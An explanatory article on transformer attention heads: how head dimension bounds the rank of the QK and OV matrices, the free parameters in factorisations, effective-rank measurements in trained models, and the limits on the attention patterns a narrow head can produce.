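# The low rank of attention heads and the hypothesis that each head performs one simple operation

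## What an attention head computes

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of positions, and its attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard example, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

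Each of those heads works in 64 dimensions, while the model around it works in 768. This strictly limits what a head can pick up from the text and what it can pass on. Researchers have also found heads whose behaviour they can describe in a phrase (one attends to the previous token, another copies a name), which led to the hypothesis that heads generally perform one simple operation each. Whether a head's small dimension supports this hypothesis depends on the details of the computation.

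### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). It replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call each token's running vector the residual stream and write d_model for its number of dimensions.

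Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each vector into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token.

Much of the later work on heads builds on the account of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from the fact that the residual stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the 768 individual coordinates need not mean anything. A direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, can carry meaning, and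 a head that adds its output in one subspace does not alter the others.

### Heads as separate units

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as follows: run all the heads, concatenate their results into one long vector, multiply by an output matrix $W_O$. This sounds as if the last step blends the heads together. It doesn't. In GPT-2 small each head produces a result $r$ of 64 numbers, so the twelve results stacked up make 768, and the layer's full output matrix is 768 by 768. Cut that matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one for each head. Then

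$$\left[W_O^{1}, \dots, W_O^{12}\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1}r^{1} + \dots + W_O^{12}r^{12}.$$

Each head has its own output matrix, 768 by 64, and the layer adds the twelve contributions. Software uses the concatenated form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. In *Patterns and Messages* (2025), a tutorial series on attention, McCormick argues that this form has misled learners into thinking that the output matrix does something more elaborate than a sum.

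Heads in the same layer do not influence each other. A head in a later layer can depend on one in an earlier layer, because its input comes from the residual stream, which by then includes the earlier head's output.

### One head, step by step

The residual vector at position $i$ is $x_i$. A head has four weight matrices, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every text. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are each 64 by 768, and $W_O$ is 768 by 64, where 64 is the head dimension, d_head.

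1. At every position the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$, each a vector of 64 numbers.
2. For a destination position $i$ and each source position $j$, it takes the dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$ and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. This is the attention score. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and the division keeps the scores in a moderate range. A mask removes all positions later than $i$, since the model is supposed to predict those.
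3. The softmax turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Take the text "the cat sat", and suppose that at "sat" the scores for the three tokens are 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the weights come out at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The table of all such weights, $A_{ij}$, is the attention pattern.
4. At every position the head also computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, again 64 numbers.
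5. It averages the values with the weights from the pattern: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
6. It multiplies by the output matrix, and the layer adds $W_O r_i$, now 768 numbers long, to the residual stream at position $i$.

A plain softmax produces weights that sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token has useful information. Elhage and colleagues noticed that in that case heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so little information moves. Because an attention pattern alone can mislead, they scaled each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before interpreting the pattern. Some newer models address the problem in their architecture. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes a learned term in the denominator of each head's softmax, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token.

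### Four matrices become two

Substitute the definitions of query, key and value into the later steps, and those three vectors disappear:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{T}W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues centered their analysis on two products of a head's weight matrices. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends by taking in two residual vectors and giving one number, the score. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head moves. It takes in the residual vector of an attended token and gives the vector that the head would add at the destination if all its attention went to that token. Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small.

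These products describe the head better than the four original matrices do, because different matrices can give the same products. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^T W_K$ changes the queries and keys, but the two changes cancel in $W_Q^T W_K$, so every score stays the same. The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way without affecting their product. The individual entries of a query or value vector therefore depend partly on how training happened to factor the product.

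Researchers use the merged matrices for analysis, but models run with the factors kept separate. The two factors of one QK matrix hold 98,304 numbers in total, while their product holds 589,824. Software also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, and storing 64 numbers for each takes much less memory than storing 768.

Elhage and colleagues trained small models with a single layer of heads and no MLP, and found errors, which they called bugs, that result from the split into "where" and "what". If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix governs how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and the OV matrix governs which continuations "keep" promotes when a token attends to it. Because the OV matrix acts only on the source token, the head cannot make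 the continuation depend on whether the destination is "in" or "at".

Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, instead of adding a position vector at the start as GPT-2 does. This puts a rotation between $W_Q^T$ and $W_K$, so the head has a slightly different QK matrix for each distance between the two tokens.

### The head with its pattern held fixed

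Five of the six steps involve only multiplication and addition. The softmax is the only nonlinear function. Its input scores are bilinear, meaning they are linear in each residual vector when the other is held constant.

Elhage and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second forces each head to use its recorded pattern, whatever its scores would have been. On the second run each head is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. The head's whole effect is to average across positions, as given by $A$, and multiply each vector by one fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. In a model made only of heads, the logits also become a linear function of the input tokens.

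Real models are not fully linear even when attention is frozen, because their MLPs are nonlinear. Transformers also normalise the residual vector before each layer by rescaling it according to its own size, which is another nonlinear operation. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside because, apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for questions about directions, but less so for questions about exact magnitudes.

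### Rank, features, superposition and ablation

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it can pass through. Compare

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & 4\end{bmatrix}\ \text{(rank 1)}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & 5\end{bmatrix}\ \text{(rank 2)}.$$

In the left-hand matrix, the second row is twice the first. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $(a, b)$ gives $(a+2b)$ times $(1, 2)$, so the output depends only on $a+2b$ and always lies on one line. With the right-hand matrix, both $a$ and $b$ can be recovered from the output. A 768-by-768 matrix can have any rank up to 768.

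A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for instance that a noun is plural or that a passage is in French. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and that the further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If these directions had to be perpendicular, GPT-2 small could hold at most 768 features. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which means that measuring one feature picks up a little of the others. In high-dimensional spaces the overlap between two directions can be small. Two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. In the 64 dimensions of a single head the typical figure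 is about 0.13, so features interfere more there.

Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream must be crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons (its individual computing units) as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already added their output to the stream, and another 100 per dimension will take input from it.

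Researchers find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means removing its output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average over many texts, and measuring how the model's predictions change. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Elhage and colleagues combined ablation with frozen attention patterns in a two-layer model. They zeroed all head outputs, recorded the loss (the model's prediction error), and then restored the outputs in stages, measuring how much the loss dropped at each stage. In that model, chains in which a second-layer head passed along what a first-layer head had already moved reduced the loss only a little. Ablating a single head gives a result that is harder to interpret, because another head may perform the same operation, in which case removing either one alone changes almost nothing.

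### Head sizes in current models

Model designers can choose the head dimension freely. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, point out that the resources an attention layer uses depend on the number of heads times the head dimension, so a designer can choose many narrow heads or a few wide ones for the same total. Recent models differ a good deal in this choice. The figures below for three recent models come from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta's Muse Glimmer team, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026).

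| Model | d_model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Head dimension | d_model ÷ head dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 45 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6,656 | 32 | 2 | 128 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 128 | 1 | 512 | 14 |

All four ratios fall within the range of roughly 10 to 100 that Elhage and colleagues gave as typical in 2021. Head dimension has not grown in proportion to model size. It is 64 in both GPT-2 small and gpt-oss-120b, though the latter's residual stream is nearly four times as wide. Developers often choose a head dimension for mundane reasons, and it seems that none choose it by asking how many dimensions a head's job requires. *GLM-5* (2026) reports raising the head dimension from 192 to 256 and cutting the number of heads by a third, because the model's developers judged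 that the head count of an earlier design, DeepSeek-V3, suited one type of chip but not others.

As the key-value column shows, some models share keys and values between heads. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one $W_K$ and one $W_V$, while each keeps its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$. In Muse Glimmer, sixteen heads share the same 128-number value for each token. Each head still has its own QK and OV matrices, but the OV matrices within a group all take their input from the same directions of the residual stream. In *DeepSeek-V4*, a single vector serves as both key and value for all 128 heads. For distant text, that vector is a compressed blend of several tokens, so the heads attend to blocks rather than to single tokens as GPT-2's heads do. *Muse Glimmer 30B* also uses gated attention, which usually means that the model multiplies the heads' outputs by further factors computed from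 the input. With this kind of gating, a head is not linear even when its attention pattern is fixed.

### Two claims of different kinds

In GPT-2 small, each head's QK and OV matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64. This follows mathematically from the shapes of their factors, so it holds for random weights as well as trained ones.

The equations above do not imply that each head performs one simple operation. That claim is a conjecture about what training tends to produce, and only the study of trained heads can support or refute it. It is also imprecise, because a head that copies whatever token it attends to could be counted as performing one operation, or one for each token in a vocabulary of fifty thousand.

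## Why the head dimension limits the rank of both matrices

### The proof

A head in GPT-2 small turns the 768 numbers of a source token's residual vector $x$ into a value of 64 numbers, $v = W_V x$, and computes its output from those 64 numbers alone. If $o_1, \dots, o_{64}$ are the columns of $W_O$, the output is

$$W_O v = v_1 o_1 + v_2 o_2 + \dots + v_{64}\,o_{64}.$$

For any $x$, the result is a weighted sum of the same 64 vectors, so all outputs lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the space its outputs fill. The OV matrix therefore has rank at most 64, although it is 768 × 768.

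The same argument covers the QK matrix. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ first turns a source vector into a key of 64 numbers, then uses those numbers as weights on the 64 columns of $W_Q^T$. Nothing here depends on what the weights are, so for every head

$$\operatorname{rank}(W_{QK}) \le d_{\text{head}}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(W_{OV}) \le d_{\text{head}}.$$

The rank can be lower (if two columns of $W_O$ are parallel, for instance), but training cannot make it higher.

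GPT-2 adds constant vectors, called biases, to its queries, keys and values, but these do not remove the limit. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that a key bias adds the same amount to all of a destination's scores, which the softmax cancels, and that a value bias only adds a constant vector to the layer's output. A query bias $b_Q$ changes the attention pattern by adding $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ to the score, but this term depends on the source token only through its 64-number key.

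### A head with one dimension

In a model with four residual dimensions and a head dimension of one, all of this fits on the page. Let

$$W_V = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0 & 2 & 0\end{bmatrix},\quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\-1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&2&0\\0&0&0&0\\-1&0&-2&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The source vector $(3, 5, 1, 2)$ has the value $3 + 2 = 5$, so the head outputs $(0, 5, 0, -5)$. The source vector $(1, 9, 2, 7)$ differs in every coordinate, but its value is $1 + 4 = 5$, so the output is the same. Every output the head can produce is a multiple of $(0, 1, 0, -1)$.

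If the head also has $W_Q = [\,0\ \ 1\ \ 1\ \ 0\,]$ and $W_K = [\,1\ \ 0\ \ 0\ \ {-1}\,]$, a destination vector $(2, 1, 1, 4)$ has the query 2. The two source vectors have the keys $3 - 2 = 1$ and $1 - 7 = -6$, so their scores are 2 and −12. The head attends far more to the first, even though it would copy the same vector from either. A difference between tokens can affect where a head attends without affecting what it moves, because the query-key and output-value matrices take their input from different directions.

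### Read and write subspaces

In GPT-2 small, the 64 rows of $W_V$ span the head's read subspace for values. A change to the residual vector that is perpendicular to all 64 rows does not affect the value. Such changes span the remaining $768 - 64 = 704$ dimensions (more if the rows are not independent). In the small example, changes within a three-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space do not affect the value, and the difference between the two source vectors, $(2, -4, -1, -5)$, lies in that subspace.

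The 64 columns of $W_O$ span the write subspace, which contains everything the head can add to the residual stream. Queries and keys each have their own read subspace. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe each head of GPT-2 small by four 64-dimensional subspaces, one for each weight matrix. To interpret a subspace, they project the vector of every vocabulary entry onto it and list the entries that keep most of their length. The three read subspaces (query, key and value) together cover at most 192 of the 768 dimensions.

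A head's value path responds at least weakly to almost every feature, even though its read subspace covers only one-twelfth of the model's dimensions, unless training has turned that subspace away from the feature. A feature direction would have to be exactly perpendicular to the subspace to have no effect, and most directions are not. A random direction has, on average, one-twelfth of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace, so a vector of length 1 typically has a component about 0.29 long there. GPT-2 also rescales each residual vector according to its size before the head receives it, so a change in one of the 704 directions perpendicular to the read subspace slightly alters the scale of everything else.

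Some uses of a head require its read and write subspaces to overlap. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads clear information out of the residual stream. These heads attend mainly to the current token, and their OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues, so along some directions they write the negative of what they read. A head can only clear a direction that it both reads and writes, so one head can clear at most 64 dimensions.

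### Counting the free numbers

A general 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, all free to vary. A matrix of rank 64 has far fewer free choices. Suppose its first 64 columns are independent. They can be anything, which gives $768 \times 64 = 49{,}152$ free numbers. Each of the other 704 columns must be a combination of those 64, and 64 coefficients fix it, which gives another 45,056. The total is

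$$64 \times (1{,}536 - 64) = 94{,}208,$$

about 16 percent of what an unrestricted matrix would have.

The model stores two factors of 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 in total. That is 4,096 more than are needed to specify their product, and $4{,}096 = 64^2$ is the number of entries in a 64-by-64 matrix. The surplus comes from the freedom to change basis inside the head, because a change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. In the one-dimensional head, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ turns the query into 4 and the keys into 0.5 and −3, but the scores are still 2 and −12. That head stores eight numbers for its QK matrix, but only seven are free.

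Morrow proves that the surplus is $d_{\text{head}}^2$ for each of QK and OV. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the surpluses total about 1.2 million parameters, or one twenty-fourth of the attention weights. If each layer had a single head of 768 dimensions, half of the query and key weights would be surplus, so splitting attention into narrow heads wastes fewer parameters.

Morrow also tested whether training moves the weights along the surplus directions, using a small character-level model trained on Shakespeare. Plain gradient descent hardly moved them, as the theory predicts, because the gradient has no component along those directions. AdamW, the optimiser most language model developers use, did move them. In another run, Morrow paused AdamW every 200 steps and replaced each head's query and key weights with a standard factorisation of the same product. The loss was no worse than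 without the replacements.

A single coordinate of a query or key in a model like GPT-2 therefore has no fixed meaning. Even if the seventeenth coordinate of a head's query is large on plural nouns, an equivalent model could spread that information over all 64 coordinates. Claims about a head's function need to rest on what the two models share: the scores, the merged matrices, and the read and write subspaces.

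### From residual vectors to the vocabulary

Elhage and colleagues extended the two matrices so that they begin and end at tokens. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Then

$$W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

each have a row and a column for every token. An entry of the left-hand matrix is the score, before scaling, between one token as destination and another as source. An entry of the right-hand matrix is the amount by which full attention to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each has some 2.5 billion entries.

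Both matrices still have rank at most 64. Multiplying by another matrix can merge directions but cannot create new ones, so a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. The billions of entries are therefore heavily interdependent. Each token contributes to the left-hand matrix only through a 64-number query and a 64-number key, and every entry is the dot product of a query and a key. The same is true of the right-hand matrix, with a value in place of the key.

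These tables are exact only when a head's input is the bare token embedding, as in the one-layer models without positional terms that Elhage and colleagues used to derive them. A head in layer 9 receives vectors that earlier layers have added to, so the tables cover only part of its input. The rank limit holds at every depth because it comes from $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, not from the input.

### Rotary positions and shared keys

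With rotary position embeddings, a head has a different QK matrix, $W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K$, for each distance between the destination $i$ and the source $j$. Each of these matrices has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, since the rotation $R_{j-i}$ acts on vectors with only $d_{\text{head}}$ entries. The matrices share the same two read subspaces of the residual stream, and the rotation only changes which query directions match which key directions.

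Rotary encoding reduces the freedom to change basis. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate as the position advances. A change of basis must now leave the score unchanged at every distance, so it must commute with all the rotations. Morrow's derivation leaves two free numbers for each pair, an angle and a scale. For a head dimension of 64, that gives 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that reordering the heads is the only other freedom on the query and key side, and that values and outputs keep their full freedom because the rotation does not apply to them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the freedom is larger if two pairs rotate at the same rate.

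A pair of query coordinates in a rotary model therefore has some fixed meaning, which is the rate at which it turns with distance, but the two numbers within the pair still have none individually. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) characterises heads without running text through the model, using quantities that stay the same under all the permitted changes.

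Grouped-query attention also leaves each head's rank limit unchanged. A head's OV matrix is still the product of its own $W_O$ and a $W_V$ with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows, even though other heads use the same $W_V$. Sharing does link the heads' changes of basis, because a change to a shared key matrix requires a matching change in every query matrix of the group. Morrow calculates the effect for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads in 8 groups and a head dimension of 128. Without sharing, the surplus in each layer's query and key weights would be 1,048,576 numbers. Grouping reduces it to 131,072, and by Morrow's formula rotary encoding reduces it further, to 1,024.

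### The sum over a layer

Low rank in each head does not imply low rank in the layer. Stack the twelve value matrices of a GPT-2 layer on top of one another and put the twelve output matrices side by side, and the sum of the OV matrices becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h} W_V^{h} = \left[W_O^{1}, \dots, W_O^{12}\right]\begin{bmatrix}W_V^{1}\\ \vdots\\ W_V^{12}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both factors on the right are 768 by 768, so the sum can have rank 768. For example, if the first head copies coordinates 1 to 64, the second copies 65 to 128, and so on, then each OV matrix has rank 64 and the matrices sum to the identity, so together the heads copy the whole vector.

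At the first token of a text, the layer applies exactly this sum, because the mask lets every head attend only to that token. At later positions the heads usually attend to different tokens, so the layer takes 64 dimensions from each head's own mixture of tokens.

This changes when heads share values. All the heads in a group multiply the same value by different output matrices, so their OV matrices sum to a matrix of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, however many heads the group has. The layer's total rank is then at most the number of key-value heads times the head dimension. This limit is $8 \times 64 = 512$ in gpt-oss-120b, whose residual stream has 2,880 dimensions, and $2 \times 128 = 256$ in Muse Glimmer 30B, whose residual stream has 6,656. A single attention layer in GPT-2 can in principle pass on a token's whole residual vector, but one in these models cannot, even if all its heads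 attend to that token.

### Singular values and effective rank

Rank counts a direction whether the matrix uses it heavily or hardly at all. To measure how heavily, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$M = \sigma_1 b_1 a_1^T + \sigma_2 b_2 a_2^T + \dots + \sigma_r b_r a_r^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

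The vectors $a_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors $b_k$. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of its piece, and the number of singular values equals the rank. For an OV matrix, a source token's component along $a_k$ reappears in the output along $b_k$, multiplied by $\sigma_k$. For a QK matrix, each piece multiplies the destination's component along $b_k$ by the source's component along $a_k$ and by $\sigma_k$, and the score is the sum of these products. The one-dimensional head above has a single piece in its OV matrix, with $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{10}$. The decomposition depends only on the merged matrix, so the head's internal choice of basis does not affect it.

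By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the first k pieces gives the best possible rank-k approximation. The squared error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The squares are therefore a natural measure of how much each piece contributes, and many papers call a singular value's share of the sum of squares its share of the "variance" or "energy".

Effective rank summarises a matrix's singular values in one number, but researchers use the term for several formulas that can give very different results, as they do for a matrix with singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1.

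| Measure | How it is computed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of nonzero singular values | 4 |
| Numerical rank | Number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest (here 0.2) | 2 |
| Variance threshold | Fewest leading singular values whose squares reach a chosen share of the total (here 90%) | 1 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | $e^{-\sum p_k \ln p_k}$, where $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 2.6 |
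| Stable rank | Sum of the squares divided by the largest square | 1.1 |

### How much of the permitted rank trained heads use

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, decomposed the QK matrices of five language models and counted the singular values needed to reach 90 percent of the variance. He did the same for the scores each head produced on 256-token passages from five books, after subtracting each destination's average score, which doesn't change the softmax. The figures are medians over heads. The column for equal singular values is arithmetic, added for comparison.

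| Model | Head dimension | QK matrix | If all singular values were equal | Scores on real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 58 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 58 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 116 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 116 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 116 | 10 |

The typical trained head uses a large part of the rank that its dimension permits. In GPT-2, the strongest direction of the median QK matrix holds only 5 percent of the variance. Lee calls the spectra flat, which is fair for GPT-2 but too strong for the other models. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the top 20 of 128 directions hold 42 percent of the variance, compared with 16 percent in a flat spectrum. Lee gives no figures for untrained weights, so it is unclear how much of this unevenness comes from training. A minority of heads with only a few strong directions would also not show up in the medians. (The abstract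 gives the number of heads as 5,888, but the models as Lee lists them have 2,928.) For the four models with rotary encoding, these figures use the QK matrix without a rotation, which applies when a token attends to itself.

Lee did not measure OV matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed effective ranks for the four separate weight matrices of each head in GPT-2 small and found averages close to 64, with some heads noticeably lower, especially in $W_O$. This suggests, but does not show, that the effective ranks of OV matrices are not far below their limit either, because a product can have a lower effective rank than its factors. This can happen when $W_V$ and $W_O$ amplify the same directions most, since the product then amplifies those directions even more relative to the others.

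On real text, however, 2 to 11 components are enough to explain 90 percent of the variance in the scores. Lee suggests that the residual vectors of any one passage occupy few of the directions that a head can read, and that other passages use the rest. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Lee reports how many components each text needs, which hardly varies, but not whether different texts use different components. If all texts used the same few directions, most of the head's capacity would be unused on ordinary text, and the explanation would be wrong.

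Components that explain 90 percent of the variance in the scores don't necessarily reproduce 90 percent of the head's behaviour. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a component that contributes little to their variance can still determine which token gets the weight. When Lee rebuilt the attention weights from the top 10 components of the scores, the absolute differences from the true weights, summed for each destination, had a median between 0.31 and 0.46, which means that 16 to 23 percent of the attention went to the wrong tokens. With 40 components, that share fell to between 3 and 7 percent.

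### Other things called low rank

The limit applies to a head's weight matrices, and it is easy to confuse with statements about the attention pattern. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the unmasked scores form a 1,024-by-1,024 table of rank at most 64, because each score is a dot product of two 64-number vectors. The pattern after the softmax has no such limit. Take a head with dimension 1 and three tokens whose queries and keys are both 0, 1 and 2. The scores and their exponentials are

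$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&2&4\end{bmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{bmatrix}1&1&1\\1&e&e^2\\1&e^2&e^4\end{bmatrix}.$$

The left-hand table has rank 1 and the right-hand one has rank 3. Dividing each row by its sum does not change either rank. With the mask that language models use, the pattern has zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, so it has full rank whatever the head dimension.

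A full-rank attention pattern can still have little variety. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) reports that GPT-2's attention patterns at a length of 1,024 tokens have a median effective rank of 314, nearly five times the head dimension, but a median stable rank of only 1.18. One component dominates hundreds of small ones. A head that attends mostly to the same default token from every position would produce a spectrum like this, because all the rows of its pattern would be nearly equal.

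Researchers also describe rank loss with depth, meaning the rank of the table of token vectors, not of a head's matrices. Without MLPs and residual connections, each transformer layer would replace every vector with transformed averages of the vectors before it. Repeated averaging would make the vectors at different positions increasingly alike, and the table would approach rank 1 even if every head had full rank. Real transformers add each layer's output to its input, which counteracts this effect. In *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in forecasting models, where the numerical rank of the token vectors starts low, because the input is a smooth series of numbers, and grows from layer to layer.

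Engineers who compress the cache of stored keys and values use "low rank" in another sense. In *AttSVD*, Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026) store a low-rank approximation of the keys that a head has computed for one prompt, which form a table with a row for each token and a column for each head dimension. They do the same with the values, and they report results on a par with the full cache at up to about 50 percent of its memory. The approximation is different for every prompt, and the head's weights do not change.

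Other methods do build the restriction into the weights. Multi-head latent attention computes the keys and values of all heads from one narrow vector per token, which limits the rank of all the heads' value matrices taken together. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) instead gives all heads in a layer a shared key matrix and a shared value matrix, and adds a small low-rank correction for each head. Only the differences between heads have low rank, and a single head can still use all of its dimensions. The paper reports an "effective rank" of 98.3 percent for this design and 98.9 percent for standard attention, but these percentages measure how much the heads of a layer differ from one another, so they cannot be compared with Lee's counts for single heads.

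## What a low-rank head cannot compute

A very narrow head cannot produce every attention pattern, even though the softmax can turn a low-rank table of scores into a full-rank pattern. On long texts, it can produce almost none of the possible patterns.

### Producing a chosen pattern on one text

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues named this limit in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020). They fixed one text of $n$ tokens and one pattern $P$, a table of positive weights in which each row sums to one, and asked whether any $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make a head produce exactly $P$. Their first theorem covers heads whose dimension equals d_model. Suitable weights always exist if this dimension is at least $n$ and the token vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others). If the dimension is smaller than $n$, some combinations of text and pattern have no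 suitable weights.

The proof of the positive half is a recipe. Because the token vectors are independent, some matrix turns the first token's vector into $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, the second's into $(0, 1, 0, \dots)$ and so on. Use that matrix as $W_K$, so that each key has a single 1 in its own place. Then choose $W_Q$ so that token $i$ has the query

$$q_i = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,(\log P_{i1}, \log P_{i2}, \dots, \log P_{in}).$$

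The dot product with key $j$ picks out one entry of this list, so the score is $\log P_{ij}$, and the softmax exponentiates it back to $P_{ij}$. Adding the same constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change its attention weights, so many sets of scores produce the same weights. For example, the scores −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39 produce the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and so do the scores 0.69, 0 and 0.

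This construction builds new weights for each text and each attention pattern. A trained head uses the same weights for every text, so the theorem does not imply that a wide enough head can produce the required attention pattern on all of them.

### The exact condition

The negative half of the theorem rests on a single counterexample with two tokens, whose one-dimensional vectors are 1 and 0. In the desired pattern, the first token splits its attention equally, and the second gives 0.75 to the first token and 0.25 to itself. No weights can produce this pattern, because the second token's vector is zero. Its query and scores are therefore also zero, so it has to attend to both tokens equally, whatever the head's rank.

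If the two tokens instead have the independent vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a head of dimension one succeeds with $W_Q = [\,0\ \ {-1.10}\,]$ and $W_K = [\,0\ \ 1\,]$. The second token's scores are 0 and −1.10, and their exponentials are 1 and 0.33, so its attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The first token has a query of zero, so it splits its attention equally, as required.

By setting the head dimension equal to d_model, the theorem mixes two obstacles: token vectors that are not independent, and a head that is too narrow. A short calculation isolates the second one. In any head, $\log P_{ij}$ is the score minus a constant that depends only on the destination $i$. Subtracting the first entry of each row from the rest of that row removes the constant:

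$$\log P_{ij} - \log P_{i1} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_1)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

These row differences form a table with $n$ rows and $n - 1$ columns. Every entry is a dot product of two vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$, so the table has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. A head therefore cannot produce $P$ if the row differences of $\log P$ have rank greater than $d_{\text{head}}$, whatever the token vectors are. If the token vectors are linearly independent, a head can produce any $P$ whose row differences of $\log P$ have rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. To construct such a head, we factor the table into queries and keys, set the first token's key to zero, and choose weights that give each token its query and key.

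For a pattern picked at random, the row differences almost always have rank $n - 1$. A head needs $n - 1$ dimensions to produce every pattern, one fewer than in the theorem. A 64-dimensional head can therefore produce every pattern on a text of up to 65 tokens. On 1,024 tokens it would need 1,023 dimensions, so it can produce almost none of the patterns.

### Three tokens that attend to themselves

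In the smallest example of this failure, a head of dimension one cannot make each of three tokens attend mostly to itself. Its queries and keys are single numbers, so a token's scores are its query times each of the three keys. The largest key gets the highest score if the query is positive, and the smallest key does if the query is negative. The token with the middle key cannot attend mostly to itself, because its key can at best tie with another and get half the weight.

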